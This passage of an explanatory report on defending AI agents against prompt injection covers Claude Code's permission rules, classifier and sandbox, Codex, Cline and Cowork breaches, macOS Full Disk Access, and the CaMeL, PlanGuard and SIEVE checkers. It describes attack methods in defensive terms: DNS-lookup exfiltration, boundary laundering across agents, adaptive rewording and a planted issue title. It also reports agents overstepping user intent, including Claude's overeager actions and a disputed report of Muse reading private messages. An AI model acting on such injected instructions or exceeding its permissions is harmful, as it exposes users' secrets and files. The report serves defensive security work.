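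MacDailyNews' *Apple explores agentic AI for Siri so it can finish tasks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Apple is exploring a version of Siri that would take on ongoing jobs, remember what the user wanted and continue without a new command for each step.

Such jobs would make both halves of Apple's check less reliable. When Siri acts within seconds of a request, the user still remembers the request and can tell whether the question on the screen fits it. If a job begins on Monday and the question appears on Thursday, many people will approve it because they vaguely recall asking for something. The system state would become less informative too. An assistant that works for a week will read dozens of emails and invitations, so its state would almost always count as suspicious. If Siri asked before every risky step, it would save the user little work. If it ignored text from earlier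 days, an attacker could plant instructions and wait, as the Gemini researchers did with instructions triggered when the user said "thanks".

Apple could instead have users make the important decisions at the start. A user planning a trip might list the people Siri may write to and set a spending limit, and the phone could enforce both all week without asking again. Instructions injected into an email could still lead Siri to book a bad hotel within the budget.

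## Coding agents on a developer's computer

Programmers already let assistants work for hours on a single request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, runs on the developer's computer, where it reads and edits files and runs commands, but the model that chooses these steps is in the cloud. OpenAI's Codex can work the same way. Coding agents are probably the most widely used systems in which the user's computer can check a cloud model's requests. Anthropic has published figures on how often its checks fail.

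Coding agents' requests are harder to check than Siri's. An app's action has a fixed name and a few arguments, but a coding agent can run shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. One command can start a program that starts several others, and together these programs can do almost anything the developer can.

### The layers in order

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The assistant searches the project, edits a file, runs the tests and perhaps downloads a missing library. Each step begins as a tool call, which software on the computer checks against permission rules. A rule can allow the call, block it or require the software to ask the developer first. Built-in rules allow reading and searching files, and developers can add their own, such as one that lets the test program run without asking.

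If no rule allows or blocks the call, it needs approval. Claude Code originally asked the developer before it changed a file, ran most commands or used the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) introduced auto mode, which replaces most of these questions. Edits inside the project folder go ahead without approval because the developer can review them later, and a classifier (a second language model) decides on most other calls. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

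Developers can also turn on a sandbox that the operating system enforces. With the default settings, a sandboxed command can read files but can write only inside the project folder and has no network access. Jiangren's *Claude Code Sandboxing* explains that the rules determine whether a command may start, while the sandbox limits what the command and any program it starts can reach.

The rules and the sandbox work on the developer's computer, but the classifier is a Claude model, so it presumably runs on a server. Someone who can tamper with the model's replies might therefore also be able to forge the classifier's approval. Only the rules and the sandbox would then remain to block harmful actions.

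### Approval fatigue

Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026. By August Anthropic put the figure at 97%. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were safe, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than repeated requests to run commands.

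Anthropic also tested this directly by hiring 1,053 people through a research vendor to do coding work in a prepared environment. Once per session, the prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline in attention is known as approval fatigue. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

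The testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake, so developers at their own computers might refuse more often. Anthropic also published the study to support its decision to make auto mode the default. Still, such effects would have to be very large to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

People who tire of approval prompts also weaken the rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run any program. Auto mode ignores rules this broad, though Anthropic concedes that its list of them will always be incomplete. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

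A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts because developers only have to approve commands that need something outside its limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. It does not give the number of sessions, and developers at other companies may need outside files and websites more often.

### What the classifier misses

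The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. As with the critic in Chrome, text on a malicious web page therefore cannot reach it directly. However, this design also prevents the classifier from checking where the agent got its information. When the agent tries to cancel a job that the user did not name, for example, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the job's number in a search or guessed it.

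A fast first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders what the first flagged. The second pass cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let more harmful actions through. Anthropic measured the complete classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
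| 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out | Missed 5.7% |

The 17% is the least certain of these figures because it comes from only 52 cases, about nine of them misses. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The figure also measures overeager help rather than attacks. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

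The safety company Apollo Research later inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic had studied some of them while making the changes, but the strengthened classifier also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a separate set that Anthropic never received. The miss rate depends heavily on the choice of cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous cases, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions, many of them file edits that the classifier never reviews.

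### A thousand actions

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions that all need approval, and 10 of them are harmful. If the check misses a share m of harmful actions and wrongly blocks a share f of harmless ones, then

harmful actions that pass = 10 × m

harmless actions blocked = 990 × f

| Who or what approves | Prompts to the developer | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
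| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A person as attentive as the paid testers | 1,000 | Not measured | 8.6 |
| The same person, with a sandbox | 160 | Not measured | 8.6, if all ten need to leave the sandbox |
| Classifier, on the commands shown to the testers | Few | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Classifier, on artificial data theft | Few | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Classifier, on real overeager actions | Few | 4.0 | 1.7 |

The fairest comparison is between 8.6 and 1.1, because the person and the classifier faced the same commands. The sandbox row is calculated as if the person paid no more attention to each of 160 prompts than to each of 1,000, which may be too pessimistic. But a harmful action within the sandbox, such as deleting work in the project folder, would go ahead without a prompt.

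The classifier causes few prompts because a blocked call goes back to Claude, which usually tries a safer approach. Claude Code returns to asking the developer after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In the last row, the classifier would block about 12 actions, eight of them harmful. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, about five out of six blocks would be false alarms. False alarms matter less here than they would with a human reviewer, because the agent usually needs only one more attempt.

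Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Claude Code and Codex under attack

Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review, as well as a Full Access mode. The testing company Trajectory Labs compared both products in July 2026, using 72 prompt injection scenarios with ten attempts at each. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results.

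| Product and model | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |

Attacks on Codex succeeded about 70% less often with Auto-review than with Full Access. The Claude results are much weaker evidence about auto mode, because the models resisted nearly every attack even without it. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who adapted to either product might do better. The company also connected both products to the same test browser, without the safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own browser extensions. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review and released GPT-6 Astra, so the Codex figures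 are out of date.

### How a permitted command leaked data

Early versions of Claude Code ran certain commands without asking the user because they seemed harmless. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how some of these commands could send secrets out of the computer. They included network diagnostic tools that look up website names in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. A lookup can reach a server run by the name's owner, so an attacker who owns a name can receive data hidden in the lookup. Instructions in a source file could therefore make the assistant read a secret key and send it out without asking the user.

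Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic fixed it by 6 June. The official record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), attributes it to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands".

The harmful request passed through the developer's computer, and the check had the complete command, but it let the command run because it was on the list of permitted commands. Embrace The Red proposed taking the network tools off the list, which closes that route. But whoever writes such a list still has to foresee everything each permitted program can do. A program that runs tests, for instance, will run any code in the project, including code the agent wrote a minute earlier.

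Limiting network destinations removes the need to predict this. In Claude Code's sandbox, programs can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each destination against a list of permitted sites and prompts the developer about new ones. This check applies regardless of which program sent the request or how the attacker disguised the command. A lookup that tries to bypass the proxy should fail to reach the internet.

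The network and file limits also depend on each other. Anthropic points out that a program able to change files anywhere on the computer could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access. A program confined to certain files but free to use the network could still send out any secret it could read.

Restricting where an agent can send data helps even when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting a prepared request into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, it told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic acknowledges that a classifier comparing Claude's actions with the user's request would have found that they matched, but a network limit would have blocked the transfer no matter who asked for it.

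### When the permitted site receives the data

EchoLeak got data out through a Microsoft service that was on the browser's list of permitted sites. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, had a similar weakness. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains only the folders the user has chosen. Its list of permitted servers had to include Anthropic's own, because Cowork cannot work without them.

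An outside security researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could exploit this. The file contained instructions and an access key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude used the key to upload the user's other files to that account. The proxy approved the transfer because the destination was Anthropic, and the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic concluded that permitting a site means permitting everything the site lets visitors do.

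It fixed the problem by adding a second check inside the virtual machine. The check passes a request to Anthropic only if the request carries the key issued for that session. Anthropic's servers could not easily have detected the attacker's upload, because it looked like any other customer's. The user's computer could detect it more easily because it had issued the session's key and could compare that key with the one in the request.

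A check must also start before the code it is meant to control. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code ran code before the user had agreed to trust anything. In the simplest case, a downloaded project included a settings file, which Claude Code followed before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to read such files only after the user has answered.

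### The Cline incident

In December 2025, the makers of Cline, another coding assistant, set up an AI agent to sort bug reports on the project's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, and the agent could run shell commands while reading it. Cline's *Post-mortem* calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

The agent ran on a temporary build server and had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a store of reusable files with the nightly job that published new versions. That job had access to the publishing keys. An attacker who controlled the agent could take over the nightly job by planting files in the store. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not respond until Khan made the flaw public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes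 and began replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong one and left an exposed key active.

On 17 February someone used that key to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. Installing it also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the computer. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to instructions in the title of a GitHub bug report. The altered version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads, some of which may have been by automated systems. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found that nobody had taken user data, but the same method could have installed malware.

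No sandbox separated the sorting agent from the publishing job. Nobody could approve the agent's actions because it ran unattended. A network limit might not have been enough either, because the agent needed to reach GitHub to do its work, and the shared store belonged to GitHub. Cline has since stopped using shared stores in jobs that handle publishing keys, and will not give any such agent shell access.

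The package installer ran the extra instruction on the developers' computers without needing a request from an assistant, so permission rules for a coding agent would not have applied. A check on the package could have helped. According to StepSecurity, legitimate Cline releases carry a signed record linking them to their source code, and the altered version had none. An installer that required this record would have rejected the altered version.

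### Full Disk Access

On a Mac, the user can give an app Full Disk Access, which lets it bypass many of the system's other limits and opens almost all of the user's data to it, including mail and messages. On 2 October 2026, Apple warned that some developers were using this access in ways that users did not fully understand, and that the risks would "grow substantially" as AI agents became more autonomous (quoted in Gruber, 2026, *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*).

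An agent with Full Disk Access can directly open the file where the Mac stores messages, so a confirmation like Siri's never appears. Coding agents can gain the same access indirectly, because a program started from Terminal, the Mac's command window, generally has Terminal's permissions. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, mentions having given Terminal Full Disk Access to avoid repeated prompts. A coding agent's own checks may then treat opening the message file like any other file read. The agent also sends the text to the backend as a tool result, over a connection it needs to work, so limiting other network destinations does not keep the text on the computer.

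Heer links Apple's warning to a disputed report by the journalist Jason Aten, who wrote that Muse, Meta's AI agent, had read and uploaded private messages without permission. Meta says Muse needs both Full Disk Access and a separate connection to Messages. Aten recalls refusing that connection and later finding it switched on. Such a dispute is hard to settle on a Mac because, as Tsai (2026) notes in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, users cannot see what an app has done with Full Disk Access.

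Apple presents the permission as intended for backup software. In *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, Voorhees (2026) calls that "nonsense" and lists app launchers, a news reader and a football game among the programs that have it on one MacBook. Voorhees still considers Apple's concern about agents well founded. Many ordinary apps need only part of the disk, but until November the permission was all or nothing.

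*Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes a middle course offered in the second test version of that release. The default button now lets the user choose particular folders. To grant full access, the user must confirm each type of data separately and then enter a password. Choosing folders protects the rest of the disk even if an injection has misled the agent, because the operating system enforces the limit. But apps still cannot specify which folders they need, so users have to follow each developer's instructions. Users also cannot let an app read files without letting it change them.

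The Mac also now displays a reminder whenever one app uses system-level control over another. Early testers have complained that they cannot dismiss the reminder, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*. The new choices apply only to new requests, so an agent that already had Full Disk Access keeps it until the user revokes it.

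## Experimental checkers and how well they test

A folder permission limits which files an assistant can read, but it cannot determine whether an email should go to the address the assistant filled in. Most of the checkers researchers have built for that problem work in one of two ways. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, and its successors make a fixed plan for the assistant using only the user's words, then track where every value in it came from. PlanGuard and SIEVE let the assistant plan as it reads, and compare each proposed action with the user's request.

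### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL divides the work between two language models, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the tool calls and how their results feed into one another. It never receives the emails or web pages those calls return. To extract something from an email, such as an address, the program passes the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value. Ordinary code, called the interpreter, runs the program and makes the calls.

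An instruction hidden in the email therefore reaches only the quarantined model. It may lead that model to return the wrong address, but it cannot add a step to the finished program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Outside text can still affect which of the program's existing steps run. For example, if the program sends Bob a text message when his email is urgent and an email otherwise, whoever wrote Bob's email controls which one is sent.

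Fixing the program in advance stops an injection from changing which actions run, but the injection can still change their arguments. To guard against this, CaMeL gives every value two labels: Sources, which records where the value came from, and Readers, which records who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that takes the tool, its arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny". Developers have to write these policies for each set of tools.

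### Sending Bob his document

Suppose the user types "send Bob the document he asked for". An email in Bob's name identifies the document and gives an address for it, but someone else could have written that email. CaMeL's program searches the inbox for the message, has the quarantined model extract the file name and the address, fetches the file and sends it. If the user has so far shared the document only with Alice, the labels might be:

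| Value | Sources | Readers | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name "Bob" | The user's request | Anyone | Yes |
| Text of the email | Inbox, from an outside sender | The user and the sender | No |
| File name | Quarantined model, from the email | The user and the sender | No |
| Recipient's address | Quarantined model, from the email | The user and the sender | No |
| Document | File store, using the file name from the email | The user and Alice | No |

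The document's contents may be perfectly reliable, but the email determined which document the program fetched, so the result depends on an untrusted value.

A policy for the send action could combine two rules:

allow only if the address is trusted, and the recipient is in Readers(document)

Nikolaou and colleagues apply the trusted-address rule to an almost identical plan, which takes Bob's address from messages in a channel. The Readers rule follows Peters-Gill and colleagues' example of a policy that stops private data from going to someone without permission to read it. Bob's document fails both rules, so CaMeL blocks it. CaMeL would also block it if the address really were Bob's, because the labels would be the same.

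The program could look Bob up in the user's contacts instead, and a policy could treat that address as trusted. The Readers rule would still block the email until the user gave Bob access, which is awkward, since people often ask for a document because they cannot open it. Without that rule, a forged email could still affect which document is sent, though not who receives it, so the real Bob might receive the payroll.

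CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, finds the untrusted address before the program runs. It converts the program into a map of every path it could take, then searches the map with a model checker, a tool that can prove whether any path breaks a rule. In the Bob case, it would reject the plan before the program opens the inbox. It then describes the failing path to the privileged model, which can write a new plan. Nikolaou and colleagues could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 benchmark policies. The other six depend on facts available only while the program runs, such as who can currently open a file.

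Checking the whole plan also allows rules about order, such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer". In a test of such rules, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows what CaMeLoT adds but is weak evidence of how often such plans occur.

### What PlanGuard does with Bob's address

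In PlanGuard, the assistant reads the email and chooses its next step in the usual way. A separate model, the isolated planner, receives only the user's request and the list of tools. As Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, describe it, this planner writes a reference set of the actions the request calls for. For Bob's document the set might be:

{search mail from Bob, find the document, send mail to Bob with the document}

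The planner cannot fill in the address or the file name because it has not read the email. When the assistant proposes a call, code compares it with the set. The code runs an exact match at once and blocks any call to a tool that is not in the set. If Bob's email persuaded the assistant to delete a folder, PlanGuard would block the deletion without interpreting the email.

The send action is in the reference set, but the assistant's proposed address does not match the planner's "Bob". PlanGuard passes such mismatches to its intent verifier, another language model, which decides whether the difference is harmless. PlanGuard includes this step because two models often write the same value differently, such as "last_week" and "lastweek". The verifier receives the user's request, the reference set, the proposed call and the assistant's reasoning. None of these reliably contains Bob's real address,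 so the verifier may have nothing to check the proposed address against.

Gong and Deng acknowledge this problem for requests such as "Pay the bill in the email". PlanGuard can confirm that the user wanted to pay something, but it cannot verify the account number. Giving the verifier the assistant's reasoning may worsen the problem. If the email claimed that Bob had changed his address, the assistant would probably repeat that claim as its reason for using the new address.

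### SIEVE's choice between code and a model

SIEVE also starts from the user's request, but it records where each argument should come from. Liang, Hu and colleagues, in *SIEVE*, distinguish three kinds of origin:

- A Literal is a value in the request itself, such as the name "Bob".
- A Field is a particular part of an earlier tool's result, such as the email field of a contacts entry.
- An Output is somewhere in an earlier result, but SIEVE cannot tell in advance exactly where.

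SIEVE can check a Literal or a Field with code. For example, if the plan takes Bob's address from contacts, SIEVE compares the proposed recipient with the contacts entry and, if everything matches, allows the call without consulting a model. An address taken from the free text of an email would be an Output, which SIEVE cannot resolve with a fixed rule, so it sends the call to a deeper check.

That check calculates a score from four numbers between 0 and 1:

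score = 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × relevance + 0.1 × source + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

A language model scores necessity by judging whether the task needs the call, given everything that has happened so far. The relevance score comes from comparing the wording of the user's request with the assistant's justification. The source score measures how reliable the origin is, and the risk score depends on the tool. SIEVE approves a call at 0.8 or above, blocks it at 0.5 or below, and asks the user in between.

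The task cannot be finished without sending an email, so the model might well give the call a necessity of 1. With a relevance of 0.9, SIEVE's risk score of 0.5 for sending email, and the worst possible source score, the total is:

0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.84

SIEVE would send the document even though the source score is zero. Provenance has too little weight here to stop a call that the model rates as necessary. If the model gave a lower necessity score of 0.8, the total would fall to 0.70 and SIEVE would ask the user.

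CaMeL therefore refuses both the genuine address and the forged one, while PlanGuard and SIEVE might accept either. In all three systems, it would help if the confirmation showed the address beside Bob's entry in the user's contacts, if he has one.

### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

Three benchmarks supply most of the evidence. AgentDojo has 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings, with injections in the tool results. InjecAgent has 1,054 prepared cases and does not run tasks from start to finish. AgentLure focuses on tasks where the assistant has to learn what to do from outside content.

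| System | Benchmark and base model | Tasks completed with no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, 57 tasks, five models | 26.3% to 52.6% | 0% to 1.8% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, all 97 tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | No attacks in this test |
| PlanGuard | InjecAgent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Not measured | 0% (72.8% without it) |
| SIEVE | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.6% (89.7% without it) | 0.34% (11.99% without it) |
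| SIEVE | AgentLure, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.5% (100% without it) | 5.94% (33.1% without it) |

The 57-task figures for CaMeL come from an outside test, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used the original developers' code and policies. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences tested, and its few failures were all in the travel tasks. It also reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of the five models. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, for example, completion fell from 89.5% to 38.6%.

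In the 97-task test, Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT without any injections. Both systems blocked the same 17 harmless tasks. On another 22, both allowed a plan that did not do what the user wanted. A better model might write better plans, but it would not remove blocks caused by strict policies.

ROPE, a later system that Ma built with several of the same colleagues, keeps the provenance rule without requiring a program in advance. It blocks a call if a sensitive argument came from untrusted content. On three of the models in *AutoDojo*, ROPE reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the reduction was about 16 points, compared with 51 for CaMeL. However, about 6% of the fixed attacks got past ROPE on GPT-4o-mini, while none got past CaMeL.

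PlanGuard's result needs more caution. Gong and Deng instructed the assistant to obey any command in a tool's result, so that the checker would not get credit for attacks the model resisted on its own. This helps explain why 72.8% of attacks succeeded without PlanGuard. Exact matching alone also cut the attack success rate to zero, but it raised false alarms on 27% of harmless cases in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. Adding the intent verifier lowered the overall false alarm rate to 1.49%. InjecAgent uses 17 tools for the user's tasks and a separate set of 62 for the attacks, so most of the attacks probably change the action itself, and PlanGuard can block them by the tool's name. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about whether PlanGuard would catch a change to Bob's address.

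PlanGuard adds one model call to write the reference set and another whenever an argument does not match. Gong and Deng do not measure the overhead of these calls. CaMeL calls its quarantined model each time the program has to interpret outside text, and developers have to write its policies.

Liang and colleagues report that SIEVE used 4,833 tokens per task on harmless AgentLure tasks, about 27% of the total of 17,837. The deeper check ran about twice per task. Sending every action to it would have raised the total to 20,154 tokens and the time from 2.07 to 2.74 seconds, without changing the share of tasks completed.

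IPIGuard, another system tested on AgentLure, requires the assistant to follow a plan made in advance. It let through 2.81% of attacks, fewer than SIEVE, but the assistant completed only 42.5% of harmless tasks. CaMeL has the same trade-off. The IPIGuard figures come from one benchmark with one base model.

SIEVE failed against 19 of 320 attacks, and Liang and colleagues found the same cause each time. The user had asked the assistant to follow instructions in an email, calendar event or other document, and the attacker had replaced all the genuine instructions there. In one case, the user wanted the assistant to carry out the action item in a meeting invitation, and the attacker had changed that item to sharing a budget file with an outsider. No genuine copy was available for comparison, and even the user might not have noticed the change. A signed original or an independent record, such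 as a contacts entry in the Bob example, would have helped.

Task completion during an attack is a less useful measure. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that some AgentDojo injections overwrite information that the user's task needs. In one, the injection replaces the contents of a bill that the user asks the assistant to pay, so even a defence that removed the injection perfectly would fail the task.

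### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL was designed for a single assistant, but many products divide the work among several agents, as Gemini does with its orchestrator. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicants' details from a database, a coordinator had them summarised, and a third agent sent the summary. An instruction planted in the database made the third agent also email the details to an outsider.

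The coordinator had correctly labelled the summary as untrusted, but included it in the sentence that told the third agent what to do. An agent protected by CaMeL treats its incoming request as the user's words, so the third agent's privileged model read the injected text and wrote a program that followed its instructions. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They also prove that if a system has more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some request will let that data alter the plan, even if every agent is secure on its own. The proof assumes that users can ask for any tool's result and can have one tool's result passed to another.

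Multi-CaMeL addresses this by sending instructions and data separately. In the Bob example, the coordinator would send the mail agent the instruction "send the document to the recipient" and attach the document and address as named values. The mail agent's privileged model could use those names in its program without reading the values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and values keep their labels when they are passed between agents.

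The researchers tested this on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Averaged over five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate copy of CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate copies used boundary laundering.

On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks for several agents, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. These agents had no policies, so blocked arguments cannot explain the loss. The cause is probably the difficulty of writing a program to handle results that the model has never read. Even these results required the researchers to add a description of every tool's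 output format. Stronger models appear to handle the difficulty better, so designs like CaMeL may become more practical over time.

### Why equal zeros can mean different things

No attacks succeeded in the reported tests of multi-CaMeL or PlanGuard, but these results don't show that either system would send a document to the right person. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran multi-CaMeL without policies, so it guarantees only that outside text cannot add actions to the plan. If the plan included sending an email, a forged address in that email would get through. PlanGuard's verifier might catch the address, but only if a language model judged it correctly.

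*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compared two pairs of defences. The first pair instructed the model to ignore commands in outside content and filtered out text containing words such as "transfer". The second required a confirmation in the platform's own records before any risky call, and limited arguments to permitted recipients and formats. Neither pair let through any of 12 kinds of attack in 30 malicious scenarios. In 20 harmless scenarios, the model completed every task with the second pair and none with the first.

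Yin also tested the defences one at a time against adaptive attacks. With the confirmation requirement, the model proposed the harmful action in 53.3% of cases, but the code blocked it every time because an attacker could not write to the platform's records. With only the added instructions, the model proposed the action in 36.7% of cases. No harm resulted, but only the model's own behaviour prevented it, so harm could be much more common with a less cautious model.

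This was a small study by one researcher, who built the defences being compared. With the better pair, 0.5% of attacks in AgentDojo's banking tasks still succeeded, through a password change that its rules did not cover. Real users can also tire of confirmation requests and approve them without checking.

*AutoDojo* compares CaMeL with PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspicious sentences, on a larger benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini, both stopped every fixed attack. When the attacker could rewrite the injections after each failure, the attack success rate rose to 28.0% against PIGuard but stayed below 1% against CaMeL, because rewording an injection can get it past a classifier but does not change its provenance label. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against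 most of the defences, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

SIEVE held up better against an attacker who knew its scoring rules, with the attack success rate rising only from 5.94% to 7.5%. But this test was much milder, because the attacker could rewrite each injection only once and could not learn from failures.

A test of a defence can show zero successful attacks because the base model already resists them. On MultiAgentDojo, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence, so its zero with CaMeL is no evidence that CaMeL helped. A system can also score zero because it does nothing useful. Ma and colleagues cite a test on another benchmark, AgentDyn, in which no attack on CaMeL succeeded but CaMeL also completed no tasks. They left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it would have needed extensive new policies.

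Test results also depend on how much the tasks leave to outside content. *AutoDojo* sorts requests on this basis. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, fixed attacks succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user had specified everything, 63.9% when the user named the action but left some details to be looked up (as in the Bob example), and 87.5% when the user left the choice of action to the content as well. A benchmark of mostly fully specified requests would therefore make any checker look better than it would in an ordinary inbox.

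### A small model on the phone

PlanGuard and SIEVE rely on a language model for the difficult cases. A phone could run a small one, and Apple already includes such a model in its operating systems. RSAC's *Rotten Apples* describes an attack on Apple's model. Injected text made the model produce output of the attacker's choosing in 76 of 100 trials, despite Apple's input and output filters. RSAC reported the attack on 15 October 2025, and Apple hardened its systems against it in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, released on 24 March 2026.

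RSAC did not test the model as a checker. But a checker's decision is also text, so an attacker who can dictate a sentence could presumably dictate the word "allow". A checker that reads Bob's email is exposed to the same hidden instructions as the assistant. SIEVE's deeper check has this weakness because it reads the task history, including any malicious text. By default, it also uses the same base model as the assistant, so an email that misleads one may well mislead the other.

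*AutoDojo* offers some support for this concern. The DRIFT system uses a language model during the task to judge whether instructions in outside content conflict with the user's request. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini and more than doubled it on the two other models in the main comparison.

A developer can keep much of an attacker's text out of the checker's input by including only the user's request and the proposed action, as Google does with the critic in Chrome. Some of that text could still get through in the action's arguments, which is also true of Chrome's critic. Gong and Deng consider such an attack difficult in practice because fields such as dates and account numbers accept only certain formats. However, the body of an email can contain any text.

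Like Claude Code's classifier, such a checker cannot tell where a value came from. In the Bob example, the origin of the address is the only clue that the call is malicious. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *SAFEHARNESS* that a checker outside the assistant's software misses the malicious content behind a call.

Provenance labels could show the checker where an address came from without exposing it to the email. Lin and colleagues label each piece of text with its type of source and how far to trust it. Using these labels, ordinary code on the phone could flag to a small model that the address came from an incoming email and differs from the one in the user's contacts. The phone could also handle the address without a model, because the mismatch is enough reason to ask the user. That would leave the model to judge whether the request calls for sending an email at all.

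That is an easier job than planning a whole task, but it is unclear how well a phone-sized model would do it. PlanGuard's tests used DeepSeek-V3.2, which is far too large for a phone. Gong and Deng propose training small models to replace it, mainly to reduce cost and delay, but leave that to future work. A small model would also need testing against adaptive attacks on the arguments it receives. Its errors would matter more if it could approve actions than if it could only ask the user about them.

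## Relay servers that rewrite a model's replies

The tests of CaMeL, PlanGuard and SIEVE mostly involved attackers who could only plant text for an assistant to read. Someone who runs a server between the device and the model can write the tool call directly. Many coding agents reach their model through such a server, known as a relay or router, which forwards each request to a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic and passes back the reply. Developers use relays to reach several providers with one account, to pay less, or to use models in countries where access is restricted.

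A relay can read and change everything that passes through it. Encryption protects the connections from the device to the relay and from the relay to the provider, but the relay decrypts every message in between. It has this access without breaking in, because the developer chose to send requests to its address.

### What 428 relays did

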